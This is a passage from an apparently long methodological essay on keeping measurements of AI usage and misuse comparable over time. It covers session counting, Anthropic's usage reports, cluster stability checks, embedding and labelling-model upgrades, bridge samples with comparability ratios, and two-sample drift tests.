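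Coding's move from chat to the API barely shows in the API's concentration figures. The top ten tasks made up 32% of API records in November and 33% in February, even though coding's share of the traffic grew. Claude Code splits coding work into smaller calls, which Anthropic's classifier labels as distinct tasks. When somebody fixes a bug in a chat, the whole conversation probably counts once, under modifying software to correct errors. When an agent fixes it, one call might count as testing and another as writing documentation. Part of what changed was where coding happened and how it was recorded, but someone who saw only the concentration figures might conclude that chat users had broadened their interests while developers carried on as before.

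*Learning curves* also contains a field that was redefined under the same label, which is easy to miss. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in the February sample, compared with 34% in November. According to a footnote, Anthropic used the 2019 version of the occupation codes for the 35% figure and the 2010 version in previous reports. Without this change in codes, the 35% figure would contradict Anthropic's statement that the category's share of chat had fallen by 18% since August 2025. The category's highest share in the earlier reports was 40%, and an 18% fall from there would leave at most 33%.

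In June 2026, Anthropic changed how it collects the data. A year earlier, most use had been in conversations, but long agent sessions had since become common, and chat transcripts no longer gave a full picture. For *Cadences*, the June report, Anthropic sampled a slice of conversations every day, whereas each earlier report had used a single seven-day sample. It added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced, such as an explanation or a spreadsheet. It also published separate monthly figures for the API and for what it calls "Claude conversations", which combine the chat product with an agent product called Cowork.

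Continuous sampling is better than sampling a single week, which can fall on a holiday or a tax deadline, but the switch makes new figures harder to compare with old ones. A difference between the week of 5 February and the average for April could mean that people changed what they do, or that the week in February was unusual. Anthropic could check by analyzing seven days of the new data the way the old reports did. Outsiders can't do this with monthly totals. They also have to convert some of the fields, because US states used to be a separate geographic level in the data files and now appear among the subregions of all countries, with codes that begin with "US-".

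The June report also illustrates why messages are a poor unit. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. If a provider counted user messages, a spammer who moved from chat or Cowork to Claude Code and wrote the same number of posts would seem to have cut back by more than 90%.

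### Putting records back into sessions

Counting sessions, the remedy in the fraud example, only works if the provider has a written definition of a session and applies it to every surface and every month. A definition might be "all records with the same session identifier, or, where there is none, all records from one account with no gap longer than 30 minutes". Keeping the gap limit constant matters more than its exact length, because shortening it to 10 minutes in June would increase that month's session count even if usage had not changed.

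Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is an example of counting an agent's use by session. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session has about four turns, and each prompt leads to around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. A log with one record per action would therefore hold something like 40 records for an ordinary session, four times as many as in the fraud example. About 2% of sessions average more than 100 actions per prompt, and about one in 2,300 averages more than 500. In a count of records, a few thousand sessions like these could obscure how everyone else used the product.

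Anthropic counted sessions throughout and found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. Splitting a session into more calls can't explain that fall, because it doesn't create more sessions. Better models, different users or a change in the product could still explain it.

The main drawback of this approach is the use it leaves out. Anthropic excluded Claude Code sessions that ran through other companies' code editors or through software development kits, and sessions in "headless" mode, where a user runs a single prompt from the command line. Much of this use is programmatic, and even when a person is present, Anthropic doesn't see the whole session. Anthropic acknowledges that the excluded non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Leaving it out is reasonable in a study of how people work with an agent, but would be a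 bad choice in a study of misuse, because a network of automated accounts, like the one Clio found producing search engine spam, would probably run in one of the excluded modes.

A provider can regroup some records into sessions only by guesswork, or not at all. In the Economic Index's API data, requests arrive independently, and no metadata links a request to earlier ones. The provider could group requests by account and time, but one account may belong to a shop whose chatbot serves thousands of customers, and this rule would merge all their conversations into one session. It could also compare texts. Software built on an API often resends the earlier conversation with each new request, so two requests that begin with the same long text probably belong together. This method fails when an agent shortens its history to save money or hands part of the work to a second agent, and it requires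 more processing of private conversations. Before relying on either rule, the provider should test it on a product whose logs include session identifiers and count how often it recovers the true sessions.

Software engineers have had the same problem with ordinary system logs. In *Continuous validation of performance test workloads*, Syer, Shang and colleagues (2016) checked whether a company's performance tests still resembled what its real users did. They first removed the parts of each log line that vary, so that "starts a chat with Bob" and "starts a chat with Dan" became the same event. Then they counted each user's events. In their example, Alice starts one chat, sends two messages, transfers no files and ends one chat, so her list is (1, 2, 0, 1). They clustered these lists and looked for groups of users who appeared in real use but not in the test.

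The method counts by user because one person who triggers an event 1,000 times affects a system differently from 100 people who trigger it ten times each, although a plain count of events is 1,000 in both cases. Of the differences the method reported, 92% were real, compared with 61% for the usual practice and 19% for a conventional statistical comparison. The method differs from those two in other ways as well, so the improvement can't all be attributed to counting by user. It would also need changes for an AI log, because it strips out as noise the text that contains most of the evidence of misuse.

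### A detector of cheating, sixteen years on

Comparable units don't help if the fields in the records have changed meaning. Levin, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, measured how much damage such a change can do in a mathematics tutoring program for schools, once called Cognitive Tutor and now MATHia. Students "game" the program when they use its help and feedback to get answers without learning. For example, they ask for hints until the program reveals the answer, or type 1, 2, 3 and so on until it accepts a number. Gaming is a fair stand-in for misuse of an AI system because researchers have to infer both from patterns of actions.

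Between 2005 and 2021, the program changed from a desktop application with several windows to a website. The newer version makes students wait a few seconds between hints. The older version counted a hint request on the first attempt at a step as a wrong answer, which lowered its estimate of what the student knew. The newer version does this only when the student requests the last hint, which gives the answer. The developers also kept adding to the list of common mistakes that the program recognises and responds to.

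The researchers had 18,737 labelled clips from the 2005–2006 school year, each a short stretch of one student's log. For 2021, they cut clips of 20 seconds or eight actions, whichever came first, and labelled them with the same software and method as before. Two people coded 60 clips to check their agreement, which was moderate (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One of them then labelled 600 more. After the researchers removed six that nobody could classify, 31 of the remaining 594 clips (5.2%) showed gaming, close to the 5.5% in the old data.

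They computed 153 numbers for each clip, such as the average time per action and the number of errors, and trained four kinds of model on them. They evaluated each model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen gaming clip a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. A model with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rank ordinary clips as more suspicious than gaming clips.

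| Model | Trained and tested on 2005 logs | Trained on 2005 logs, tested on 2021 logs | Trained and tested on 2021 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.716 | 0.738 |
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.509 | 0.929 |
| Neural network | 0.649 | 0.398 | 0.879 |
| XGBoost | 0.763 | 0.333 | 0.921 |

(The paper's prose swaps some of these values. The ones here are from its table of results.)

A decision tree sorts clips by a series of yes-or-no questions. Random forest and XGBoost combine many such trees, and both beat the single tree when the training and test data came from the same period. When trained on 2005 logs and tested on 2021 logs, random forest did no better than guessing, and XGBoost put about two thirds of the pairs of clips in the wrong order. Researchers usually choose a model by testing it on students from the same period who weren't in the training data, which would have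 favoured random forest and XGBoost over the single tree.

The single tree's apparent stability rests on only 31 gaming clips. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around its 0.716 runs from about 0.61 to 0.82, so the tree may have lost nothing or half of its advantage over chance. XGBoost's failure is much more certain, because its interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.42, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

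In the 2005 data, XGBoost depended mostly on how the program had classified each answer. An answer could be correct, a "bug" (a mistake the program recognised and had feedback for) or an "error" (any other mistake). Separating bugs from errors was useful because recognised mistakes may reflect genuine misunderstanding, while odd ones may come from systematic guessing. As the developers updated the program to recognise more mistakes, it began to log as bugs answers that it used to log as errors. If a student in 2021 guesses exactly as students did in 2005, the program may therefore log many of the guesses as bugs, and an old model could classify them as honest effort. This would help explain how a detector could perform worse than chance.

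Answer correctness means the same thing in both years, and Levin and colleagues think this may be why the decision tree still worked well. The tree trained on old data also used a wider range of features, including whether the student was attempting a step for the first time. Models trained on the 2021 data relied more on behaviour, above all how many of a student's recent actions were on the same step of a problem.

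Levin and colleagues say they can't tell which change caused the decline. The interface, the lessons and the students all changed over those years, and feature importance shows which features a model used but not why it failed. They suggest labelling clips from just before and just after a single design change. This is similar to a bridge sample, in which the old and new pipelines process the same conversations.

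A model's performance on new logs can fall substantially within a year. In *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* (2025), Lee and Heffernan tested models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They used logs from ASSISTments, an online learning platform, covering five school years from 2019–2020 to 2023–2024. Every model's AUC fell as the gap between the training data and the test data grew. The steepest fall was from 0.95 to 0.77, and much of it came within a single year.

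The model whose performance fell most used the identity of each exercise as its input. A second version, which used the skill being practised, avoided the sharp drop in the first year. This fits what happened with bugs and errors, since a skill such as adding fractions outlasts any particular exercise. Lee and Heffernan conclude that more complex models degrade more, but their evidence is mixed. Their text says the most stable model was one of the simplest, but the description of their graph says it was two others, one of them a neural network. They also concede that a falling AUC is little help in identifying the mechanism. These were pandemic years, so the students may also have changed.

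Their sampling method is worth copying. One year had more than 21 times as many logs as another, so they needed samples of equal size. They drew samples of 50,000 whole assignments, because drawing single answers at random would have separated each answer from the ones around it. An assignment is one student's work on one set of problems. The same method suits agent logs. If a provider keeps a random tenth of all calls and each session has ten calls, about 35% of sessions (0.9¹⁰) are lost completely, and most of the rest are reduced to a single call. Keeping every call from a random tenth of sessions takes the same storage and leaves those sessions whole.

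### Stamps, surfaces and features that last

If each line of the tutoring logs had included the program version that produced it, later researchers could at least have matched the failures to the changes. In an AI log, a version stamp records the surface, the product release, the model that answered, the log format and the sampling rate in force. When the pipeline processes the record, it adds the classifier and taxonomy versions. Anthropic, for instance, switched its Economic Index classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between the August and November samples, and it had found earlier that such switches usually have modest effects. Every record needs a stamp because two records from the same minute can come from different versions during a staged release.

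Knowing the sampling rate lets an analyst correct for uneven sampling. Suppose the provider in the fraud example keeps all 80,000 chat sessions but only a tenth of the 20,000 agent sessions. The log then holds 82,000 sessions, and fraud seems to make up 0.61% of them. Counting each logged agent session ten times brings the total back to 100,000 and the share back to 0.50%. Weighting can't recover the dropped sessions, however, so a scam that occupied 30 agent sessions would leave only about three to examine.

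Stamps take little storage. The hard part is getting every product team to fill them in and to raise the version number when a field keeps its name but changes its meaning, which people tend to forget. Nobody can reliably add stamps to old records later. Analysts may also use them to divide the data too finely. Three surfaces, four releases and three log formats make 36 combinations, so 500 fraud sessions would average about 14 per combination. An unusual combination of versions can also help identify a user, so the stamps need the same protection as the rest of the record.

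Analysing each surface separately can show where a difference between them comes from. In *Cadences*, Claude rated how much it had decided on its own in each conversation, from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. Among conversations that used Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, so Claude Code users' choice of stronger models doesn't explain all of it. A pooled average would have risen as Claude Code's share of usage grew, even if people's habits on each surface had stayed the same.

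But separate figures for each surface can also mislead when people move between surfaces. In the fraud example, the chat page had 500 fraud conversations both before and after the release, while its total sessions fell from 100,000 to 80,000. Its fraud rate rose from 0.50% to 0.63% only because 20,000 harmless programming sessions moved elsewhere. The provider therefore needs the total across all surfaces, counted by session, as well as the separate figures. When surfaces are analyzed separately, a scammer who plans in chat and carries out the plan with an agent will appear as two smaller problems. Separate analysis also takes more reviewing, since each surface has its own clusters and somebody has to work out which of them describe the same activity.

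The last precaution is to describe sessions by features that a redesign is unlikely to change, such as what the user asked for, who would receive the result and whether money changes hands. Clio's short summaries of each request are one such feature. For coding agents, another is the record of lines added or deleted. Anthropic used this record to check its session labels and found that more than 90% of the sessions its classifier labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. The number of messages is a poor choice, as the blog posts show, and so is anything tied to a particular button or file format.

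Durable features usually reduce accuracy, because the details that go out of date are often the most informative while they last. In the 2021 tutoring logs, the decision tree reached 0.738 and random forest 0.929. For known kinds of misuse, an alternative may be to label new data after each big redesign. In the same table, a random forest trained on fewer than 600 new clips did far better on the 2021 logs than any model trained on more than 18,000 old ones. Kinds of misuse that nobody has identified yet have no labels to renew, so finding them has to rely on durable features, despite their lower accuracy.

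## Telling pipeline changes from changes in use

Even when the records from two months are comparable, the pipeline can sort them differently, often because one of its stages uses a new model. But clusters also change when an analyst runs the same pipeline twice on the same month's records. This variation is worth measuring first, because a month-to-month change smaller than it is not evidence that use has changed.

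### Two runs on the same records

K-means starts from provisional centres, which the software usually picks at random. Suppose embeddings were single numbers and four records lay at 0, 1, 10 and 11, with k = 3. If the centres start at 0, 1 and 10, the algorithm stops at {0}, {1} and {10, 11}. If they start at 1, 10 and 11, it stops at {0, 1}, {10} and {11}. The total squared distance from the records to their centres is 0.5 either way, so neither result is better. If the record at 10 is a phishing email and the one at 11 is a phishing text message, an analyst who got the first result on Monday and the second on Tuesday would seem to have discovered a new cluster of text-message phishing, even though the records were the same.

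von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, a review of the theory, calls this "jumping" between solutions. Clusters also "jitter". Two random halves of a month's log have slightly different averages, so the centres move a little and the borders move with them. Jittering roughly halves when the sample becomes four times as large, but more data doesn't prevent jumping, which von Luxburg suspects is the bigger problem. Fixing the random starting point makes a run repeatable, but the result is just as arbitrary as before.

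The Jaccard coefficient measures how far two clusters contain the same records:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index (J) of two clusters is the number of records in both divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a cluster has 100 sessions in one run, its closest match in the next run has 90, and they share 70. Then J = 70/120, or 0.58. A chart of cluster sizes would show a drop of only 10%, although 30 of the original 100 sessions are no longer in the cluster.

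In 2007, the statistician Christian Hennig based a stability check on the Jaccard coefficient. The analyst clusters the whole dataset, then draws a bootstrap sample, a dataset of the same size picked at random with replacement, so some records appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst clusters the sample, finds the closest match for each original cluster, and calculates the Jaccard coefficient between the two, counting only records in the sample. A cluster's stability is its average coefficient over about 100 samples. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the manual page for Hennig's software, advises against trusting clusters that average below 0.6. From 0.6 to 0.75, a cluster may reflect a real pattern, but it's doubtful which records belong to it. A valid, stable cluster should average at least 0.75. A cluster counts as dissolved in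 any sample where its coefficient is 0.5 or less.

For a pipeline like Clio, 100 draws are cheap if the analyst reuses the stored embeddings, but this tests only the clustering. The summariser may also word a conversation differently each time. Summarising 100,000 conversations 100 times to measure that variation would cost about $4,500 at Clio's 2024 prices. Summarising them five times would cost about $225 and give a rough estimate.

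### Stable clusters can still be wrong

Grech and Clough (2016), in *Investigating cluster stability when analyzing transaction logs*, tried a version of Hennig's check on search logs from WorldCat.org, a catalogue of library holdings. They described each session by five numbers, such as its duration and the number of searches. They used DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and can leave records unclustered, and found ten clusters. Across 100 samples of 10,000 sessions each, the clusters' stability ranged from 0.20 to 0.96, and larger clusters tended to be more stable (a correlation of 0.67).

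The three smallest clusters, each with 1% or 2% of the sessions, scored between 0.20 and 0.45. Grech and Clough think these clusters should probably have been part of larger ones, but the sample size may also have mattered. They had set the algorithm to require at least 200 sessions per cluster, and a cluster with 1% of the sessions would have only about 100 in a sample of 10,000. If they kept that setting for the samples, the two smallest clusters had little chance of reappearing, even if they were real. New misuse usually starts small, so a provider that discards every unstable cluster may also discard new misuse.

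The most stable cluster (0.96) was probably an artefact. Its sessions lasted about eight minutes but contained no searches or viewed items. Grech and Clough suspect that these people were using WorldCat through other services, whose actions the five numbers didn't capture. A gap like that appears in every sample, so the cluster it creates is very stable.

Von Luxburg explains why this can happen even with perfect data. If there are three groups of records, two of them close together, and k is set to 2, a version of k-means that always found the best solution would merge the two close groups every time. The result would be perfectly stable even though k is wrong. In the same way, phishing letters and genuine bank notices could share a cluster in all 100 draws. A low score is better evidence than a high one, because it means either the cluster or the method is unreliable. But the theory behind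 these scores holds for around ten clusters, not a hundred, and Clio can use thousands.

K-means also works best when the groups are well separated, but Tamkin and colleagues describe their data as "a continuous manifold of conversation types". Sales emails shade into pushy sales emails, and those into spam, with no gap between them. K-means still draws borders through these crowded regions, where a small shift moves many records into a different cluster.

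When there are many dimensions, a small shift in each can together change much of a cluster's membership. For example, a cluster could be a ten-dimensional cube evenly filled with records, inside a larger region of the same density. If the cube moves by 5% of its width in each dimension, it keeps 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its records. The Jaccard coefficient between the old and new cubes is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. Under Hennig's guidelines the cluster has dissolved, although its centre still represents much the same kind of conversation.

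In data like Clio's, a cluster's description is probably more reliable than its list of members, and its size depends partly on where the pipeline draws the borders between clusters. A provider can measure how much the size varies by running the pipeline 20 times on the same month of data. If the phishing cluster ranges from 0.10% to 0.16% of sessions across those runs, then a rise from 0.12% to 0.15% the next month could be due to that variation alone.

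### A new summariser or embedding model

For the same request, the old summariser might write "draft an email asking customers to confirm their account details" and the new one "draft an email posing as a bank". The second summary's embedding will probably be closer to those of other fraud summaries, so a fraud cluster grows. Adjusting the embeddings cannot restore details the summariser left out. To measure the effect, the provider can have both models summarise the same conversations and run the rest of the pipeline on each set.

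Small edits to the prompt need the same check. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can significantly change a model's labels, especially in tasks that require interpretation. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that hosted models may also change without notice.

A new embedding model causes a different problem, because each model has its own coordinate system. Suppose each embedding were a pair of numbers, and the old model put phishing at (1, 0) and recipes at (0, 1), while the new one put phishing at (0, 1) and recipes at (−1, 0). The two topics are the same distance apart in both models, so either model would produce the same clusters. But an analyst who compared new embeddings with the old cluster centres would label this month's phishing as recipes.

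The cleanest remedy is to re-embed the archive with the new model, which requires the provider to still have the texts and enough computing time. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) gives about 100 GPU-hours for re-embedding and indexing a million items in one passage, and at most one GPU-hour for embedding them in another. Clio embeds only short summaries, so the lower figure is probably closer, and many providers would then have little reason to avoid re-embedding.

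Another remedy is to learn a map from the new coordinates to the old ones. The analyst embeds a sample of texts with both models. Let the columns of a matrix A be the old embeddings and the columns of B the new embeddings of the same texts. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the matrix R that minimises

‖A − RB‖² subject to RᵀR = I

Under this condition, R can rotate or reflect the new embeddings but not stretch them, so the distances between them stay the same. The standard factorisation ABᵀ = UΣVᵀ gives R = UVᵀ. In the two-number example, R is a quarter turn that takes phishing back to (1, 0). *Cost Scales with Change, Not Corpus Size* (2026) proposes the same kind of rotation, fitted on a small set of anchor texts. More flexible maps can also stretch or bend the space.

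Researchers disagree about how well such maps work. Vejendla fitted them on 20,000 pairs, then tested whether a search with a mapped query still found the ten texts that the new model ranked closest. On three text collections, the rotation recovered 95% to 97% of those texts, and a small neural network recovered 98% to 99%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Bill Falls* that a map should instead be compared with the old model, since it is only useful if it does better than keeping that model. In a typical upgrade they tested, the old model put 83% of the relevant passages in its top ten results and the new model 88%. With a rotation between the two models, the figure was 41%. They tried five kinds of map on 15 pairs of models, and on 14 pairs every map did worse than the old model. On the remaining pair, two models from the same family, the gain was too small to count as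 an improvement. The two papers used different models, texts and scoring, so their results could differ for several reasons. But Zhao and colleagues tested many more pairs, and their results show that it is risky to rely on a map without testing it.

Clustering may tolerate more error than search, because a record only has to fall in the right region, and a map may be good enough to follow a broad topic such as business emails. It is less promising for misuse, because the failures Vejendla reported were mostly texts on the border between two topics and texts with rare names, and a new kind of fraud could easily involve both. A single map also did worse when parts of the data had shifted in different ways. In a test built to show this, one map recovered 85% and two specialised maps recovered 94%. Before using a map, a provider can apply it to records it wasn't fitted on and count how many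 fall in the same cluster as they would under the old model.

The provider can also keep the old model running beside the new one. This continues the old series without a break, but the provider has to maintain a second pipeline and accept all the old model's weaknesses. It also requires the old model to remain available. Clio's 2024 embedding model is public, so anyone can keep a copy, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet is no longer available.

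### A new labelling model

Replacing the model that counts sessions in a misuse category can change the count a lot. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using 12 versions of the task and running each three times. GPT-5.4 labelled an average of 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech across the versions, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

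Repeating a run would not have revealed this. Agreement was high when the model and the version of the task stayed the same (median kappa 0.91), and fell to 0.76 when only the version of the task changed. The effects also differed between models. Putting six tweets in one prompt raised the hate speech count for three models and lowered it for four, so a provider can't apply a correction measured on one model to the next. These models were mostly unrelated, though, and successive versions of one model may differ less.

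Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did compare successive versions. They took three families of open models and had an older and a newer version of each score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, and each calls for a different response:

| What changes | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | All scores shift, but the order stays the same | Recalibrate the scores |
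| Order | Some pairs of items swap places | Score the old items again |
| Resolution | Scores bunch together | Don't use the new model |

The change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly shifted the whole scale, making scores about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. If that happened to Clio's concern score, reviewers could no longer use it to decide which clusters to read first. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) likewise found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that upgrades can't be treated as interchangeable. Only one of the upgrades they tested between consecutive versions robustly improved accuracy.

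Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 calls before a new model scores anything important. The test items have to come from the provider's own logs, because the Mistral version that failed on research proposals could still tell code reviews apart. Textbook cases can also exaggerate a change in strictness. The newer Gemma model looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a specially constructed set but only 0.11 on ordinary proposals.

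*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen audit set, rerunning it at every version change, and pausing if kappa moves by more than, say, 0.05. This is a sensible check for common categories but a poor one for rare misuse. If a new model misses a quarter of the 80 fraud cases that the old one caught in a set of 10,000 conversations, only 20 labels (0.2%) change, so overall agreement would barely move.

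### Bridge samples

A bridge sample lets the provider compare the old and new pipelines' counts for each category. Health statisticians do the same when the classification of diseases changes. In 1999, the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, and deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia fell to about 64,000, from about 92,000 the year before. The National Center for Health Statistics had coded most 1996 death certificates under both revisions, and the new rules assigned only about 70% as many deaths to this category, mainly because they more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another disease. Since 70% of 92,000 is about 64,000, the new rules account for nearly all of the fall.

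The 70% is a comparability ratio, the number of cases under the new system divided by the number under the old one. For an AI log, suppose a provider runs both pipelines on 10,000 conversations from the last month before a switch. The old pipeline puts 80 of them in a fraud category and the new one 60, so the ratio is 60/80 = 0.75. The old pipeline's figure for that month was 0.80%. Next month the new pipeline reports 0.66%, which looks like a fall. In old units, however, it is 0.66/0.75 = 0.88%, a rise of a tenth. (The ratio only converts one pipeline's count into the other's. Both may be wrong, and correcting for classifier error is a separate step.)

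A ratio from so few cases is uncertain, and how uncertain depends on whether the two pipelines chose the same conversations. Let a be the number that both put in the category, b the number that only the old one did, and c the number that only the new one did. The ratio is R = (a + c)/(a + b), and the standard error of its logarithm is approximately

√[(b + c) / ((a + b)(a + c))]

The table shows two ways to get 80 and 60. It assumes the monthly figures come from the whole log, so only the ratio is uncertain.

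| Both | Old only | New only | Ratio (95% interval) | Next month in old units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 0.75 (0.66 to 0.85) | 0.78% to 1.00% |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.75 (0.60 to 0.93) | 0.71% to 1.10% |

Both ranges include 0.80%, so fraud may not have risen. Ruling that out would take a bridge sample of about 18,000 conversations in the first case and 53,000 in the second. The provider would need fewer conversations if it ran the new pipeline on every conversation that the old one put in the category, plus a random sample of the others. It can't skip the others, because they include the fraud that only the new pipeline detects.

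A large sample doesn't make the ratio reliable if the mix of conversations within the category changes. Suppose the 20 conversations that only the old pipeline caught were all phishing by text message, which the new pipeline puts in another category. Converting with the ratio is then accurate only if text-message phishing remains a quarter of the category. If it doubled, from 0.20% to 0.40% of conversations, the old pipeline would have reported 0.66% + 0.40% = 1.06%, well above the converted 0.88%. Running a few bridge conversations through both pipelines each month, while the old one still runs, would show whether the ratio is drifting.

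### When the old conversations are gone

A provider needs a comparability ratio only for months whose totals it has kept but whose conversations it no longer has. If it still has last month's conversations, it can run the new pipeline on all of them and compare 0.66% with the result, which the bridge sample suggests would be around 0.60%. Re-running is also the only way to get an earlier figure for a category that exists only in the new pipeline, because an old count of zero gives no ratio.

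There can be many such months, because privacy rules and users' own choices remove conversations from the logs. Anthropic runs Clio under its general retention policies, and Tamkin and colleagues exclude organisations with "Zero Retention" agreements, so those organisations' conversations can't be in a bridge sample either. Suppose a provider deletes conversations after 30 days, loses access to its old labelling model on 1 June and has the new pipeline ready on 10 July. By then it has deleted every conversation the old model labelled, so it can't calculate a ratio for any category. The old and new pipelines have to overlap before the provider loses the old model.

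Deletion can also bias the ratio. If users delete half of the fraud conversations at random, the 80 and 60 become about 40 and 30, and the ratio is still 0.75 but less certain. But the people behind the text-message phishing may be more careful than the others. If they delete 15 of the 20 conversations that only the old pipeline had caught, and the provider takes both counts from what remains, the counts are 65 and 60 and the ratio is 0.92. Next month's 0.66% then converts to about 0.72%, which makes the rise look like a fall. Keeping flagged conversations longer than others creates a similar bias, because the remaining conversations are the ones that the old system was good at catching.

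Running both pipelines on conversations as they arrive avoids most of this, because few users will have deleted anything yet. The provider can then keep the three counts a, b and c for each category after the conversations are deleted. If it also keeps the summaries, it can re-embed them later, though it can't summarise the conversations again. But summaries sometimes contain private details, so the provider may have to delete them at the same time as the transcripts.

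Converting a figure across several upgrades means multiplying their ratios, so the errors accumulate. After four upgrades, each with a ratio as uncertain as the one in the first row of the table, the standard error doubles, and a converted figure could be off by roughly a quarter in either direction. Running every new pipeline on the same permanent set of invented or public conversations would avoid multiplying ratios. This can show that a new pipeline behaves differently, but the resulting ratios may not hold for real traffic, where people word their requests differently and have more reason to hide what they are doing.

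## Testing whether use has shifted, and why

Even if a provider runs the same pipeline on conversations from May and June, the results will differ a little because samples vary by chance. A two-sample test estimates whether the difference is too large to be chance. The analyst assumes that both samples come from the same distribution and calculates a number that measures how far apart they are. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the assumption is true. If the p-value is below a limit set in advance, often 5%, the analyst concludes that the distribution has shifted. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real shift.

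Classical tests compare one number per record, such as its length. A conversation's embedding has hundreds of numbers, so comparing conversations requires other methods, mainly maximum mean discrepancy, the classifier two-sample test and MAUVE.

### Comparing average similarity

An analyst can use a function to score every conversation's embedding, then compare the average score in May with the average in June. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the largest difference between these averages that any function in a chosen class can produce. The class contains only smooth functions, because a jagged enough function could give every May conversation a 1 and every June conversation a 0 even if nothing had changed.

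Nobody has to search for the best function, because a kernel gives the answer directly. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two embeddings. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For m conversations x from May and n conversations y from June, the usual estimate is

MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j)

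MMD² is estimated as the average similarity within May, plus the average similarity within June, minus twice the average similarity between the months. If nothing has shifted, the estimate differs from zero only by chance. To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the month labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an MMD² at least as large as the original data did. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the same estimate and still describes MMD as a popular approach.

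A simplified case shows how little a rare topic's growth can affect MMD. If conversations fall into separate topics, with a similarity of 1 within a topic and 0 between topics, MMD² equals Σ(p_i − q_i)², where p_i and q_i are the shares of topic i in the two months. A rise in recipe requests from 20% to 22% adds 0.02² = 0.0004 to MMD². A rise in one kind of fraud from 0.1% to 0.3% adds 0.002² = 0.000004, a hundredth as much, even though the fraud's share has tripled.

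The kernel width σ can make this worse. Analysts often set it to the median distance between records. If the median is 1.2, and phishing emails lie about 0.6 from genuine business emails, their similarity is exp(−0.36/1.2), or about 0.74. Replacing some business emails with phishing would then hardly change MMD. A smaller σ would separate them better, but the estimate would be noisier.

MMD can also help an analyst find what changed. The analyst can subtract each conversation's average similarity to June's conversations from its average similarity to May's. The conversations with the lowest values are the most typical of what is more common in June.

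The computation required grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 100,000 conversations contain about 20 billion pairs. Gretton and colleagues offer a faster version that uses fewer pairs, and work continues on tests that need less computation, for example in *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025).

No test is guaranteed to detect every difference at a fixed sample size. Gretton and colleagues show this with a construction that could plausibly occur in a log. Suppose bots have a stock of a million prompts copied from real users and keep sending them in random order. More than 60% of the time, a sample of 1,000 bot prompts will contain no repeats. Its embeddings will then look exactly like those of 1,000 prompts from real users, though account records might still reveal the bots.

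### A classifier that guesses the month

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the months apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label one sample 0 and the other 1, shuffle them together, train a classifier on part of the data, and measure its accuracy on the held-out rest. If the samples come from the same distribution, accuracy should be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n held-out records. With 10,000 held-out conversations, the standard deviation is half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 51% would be fairly good evidence of a shift.

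The classifier can learn which differences matter, whereas MMD depends on the kernel the analyst chose. In one experiment with about 200 held-out papers, the classifier distinguished conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning almost every time, while the standard MMD test did so 91% of the time. The classifier's result is also easy to use, because the analyst can read the conversations it most confidently assigned to June.

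Those conversations may be of little use. In June 2026, many of them would probably have mentioned the football World Cup, and others would have included the date. A classifier can use such clues to reach well above 50% accuracy even if misuse hasn't changed.

The test also has statistical weaknesses. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the test is unsuitable for small datasets because it can't use the whole sample to measure accuracy, and that counting right and wrong predictions reduces its statistical power.

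### MAUVE and the shifts in WildChat

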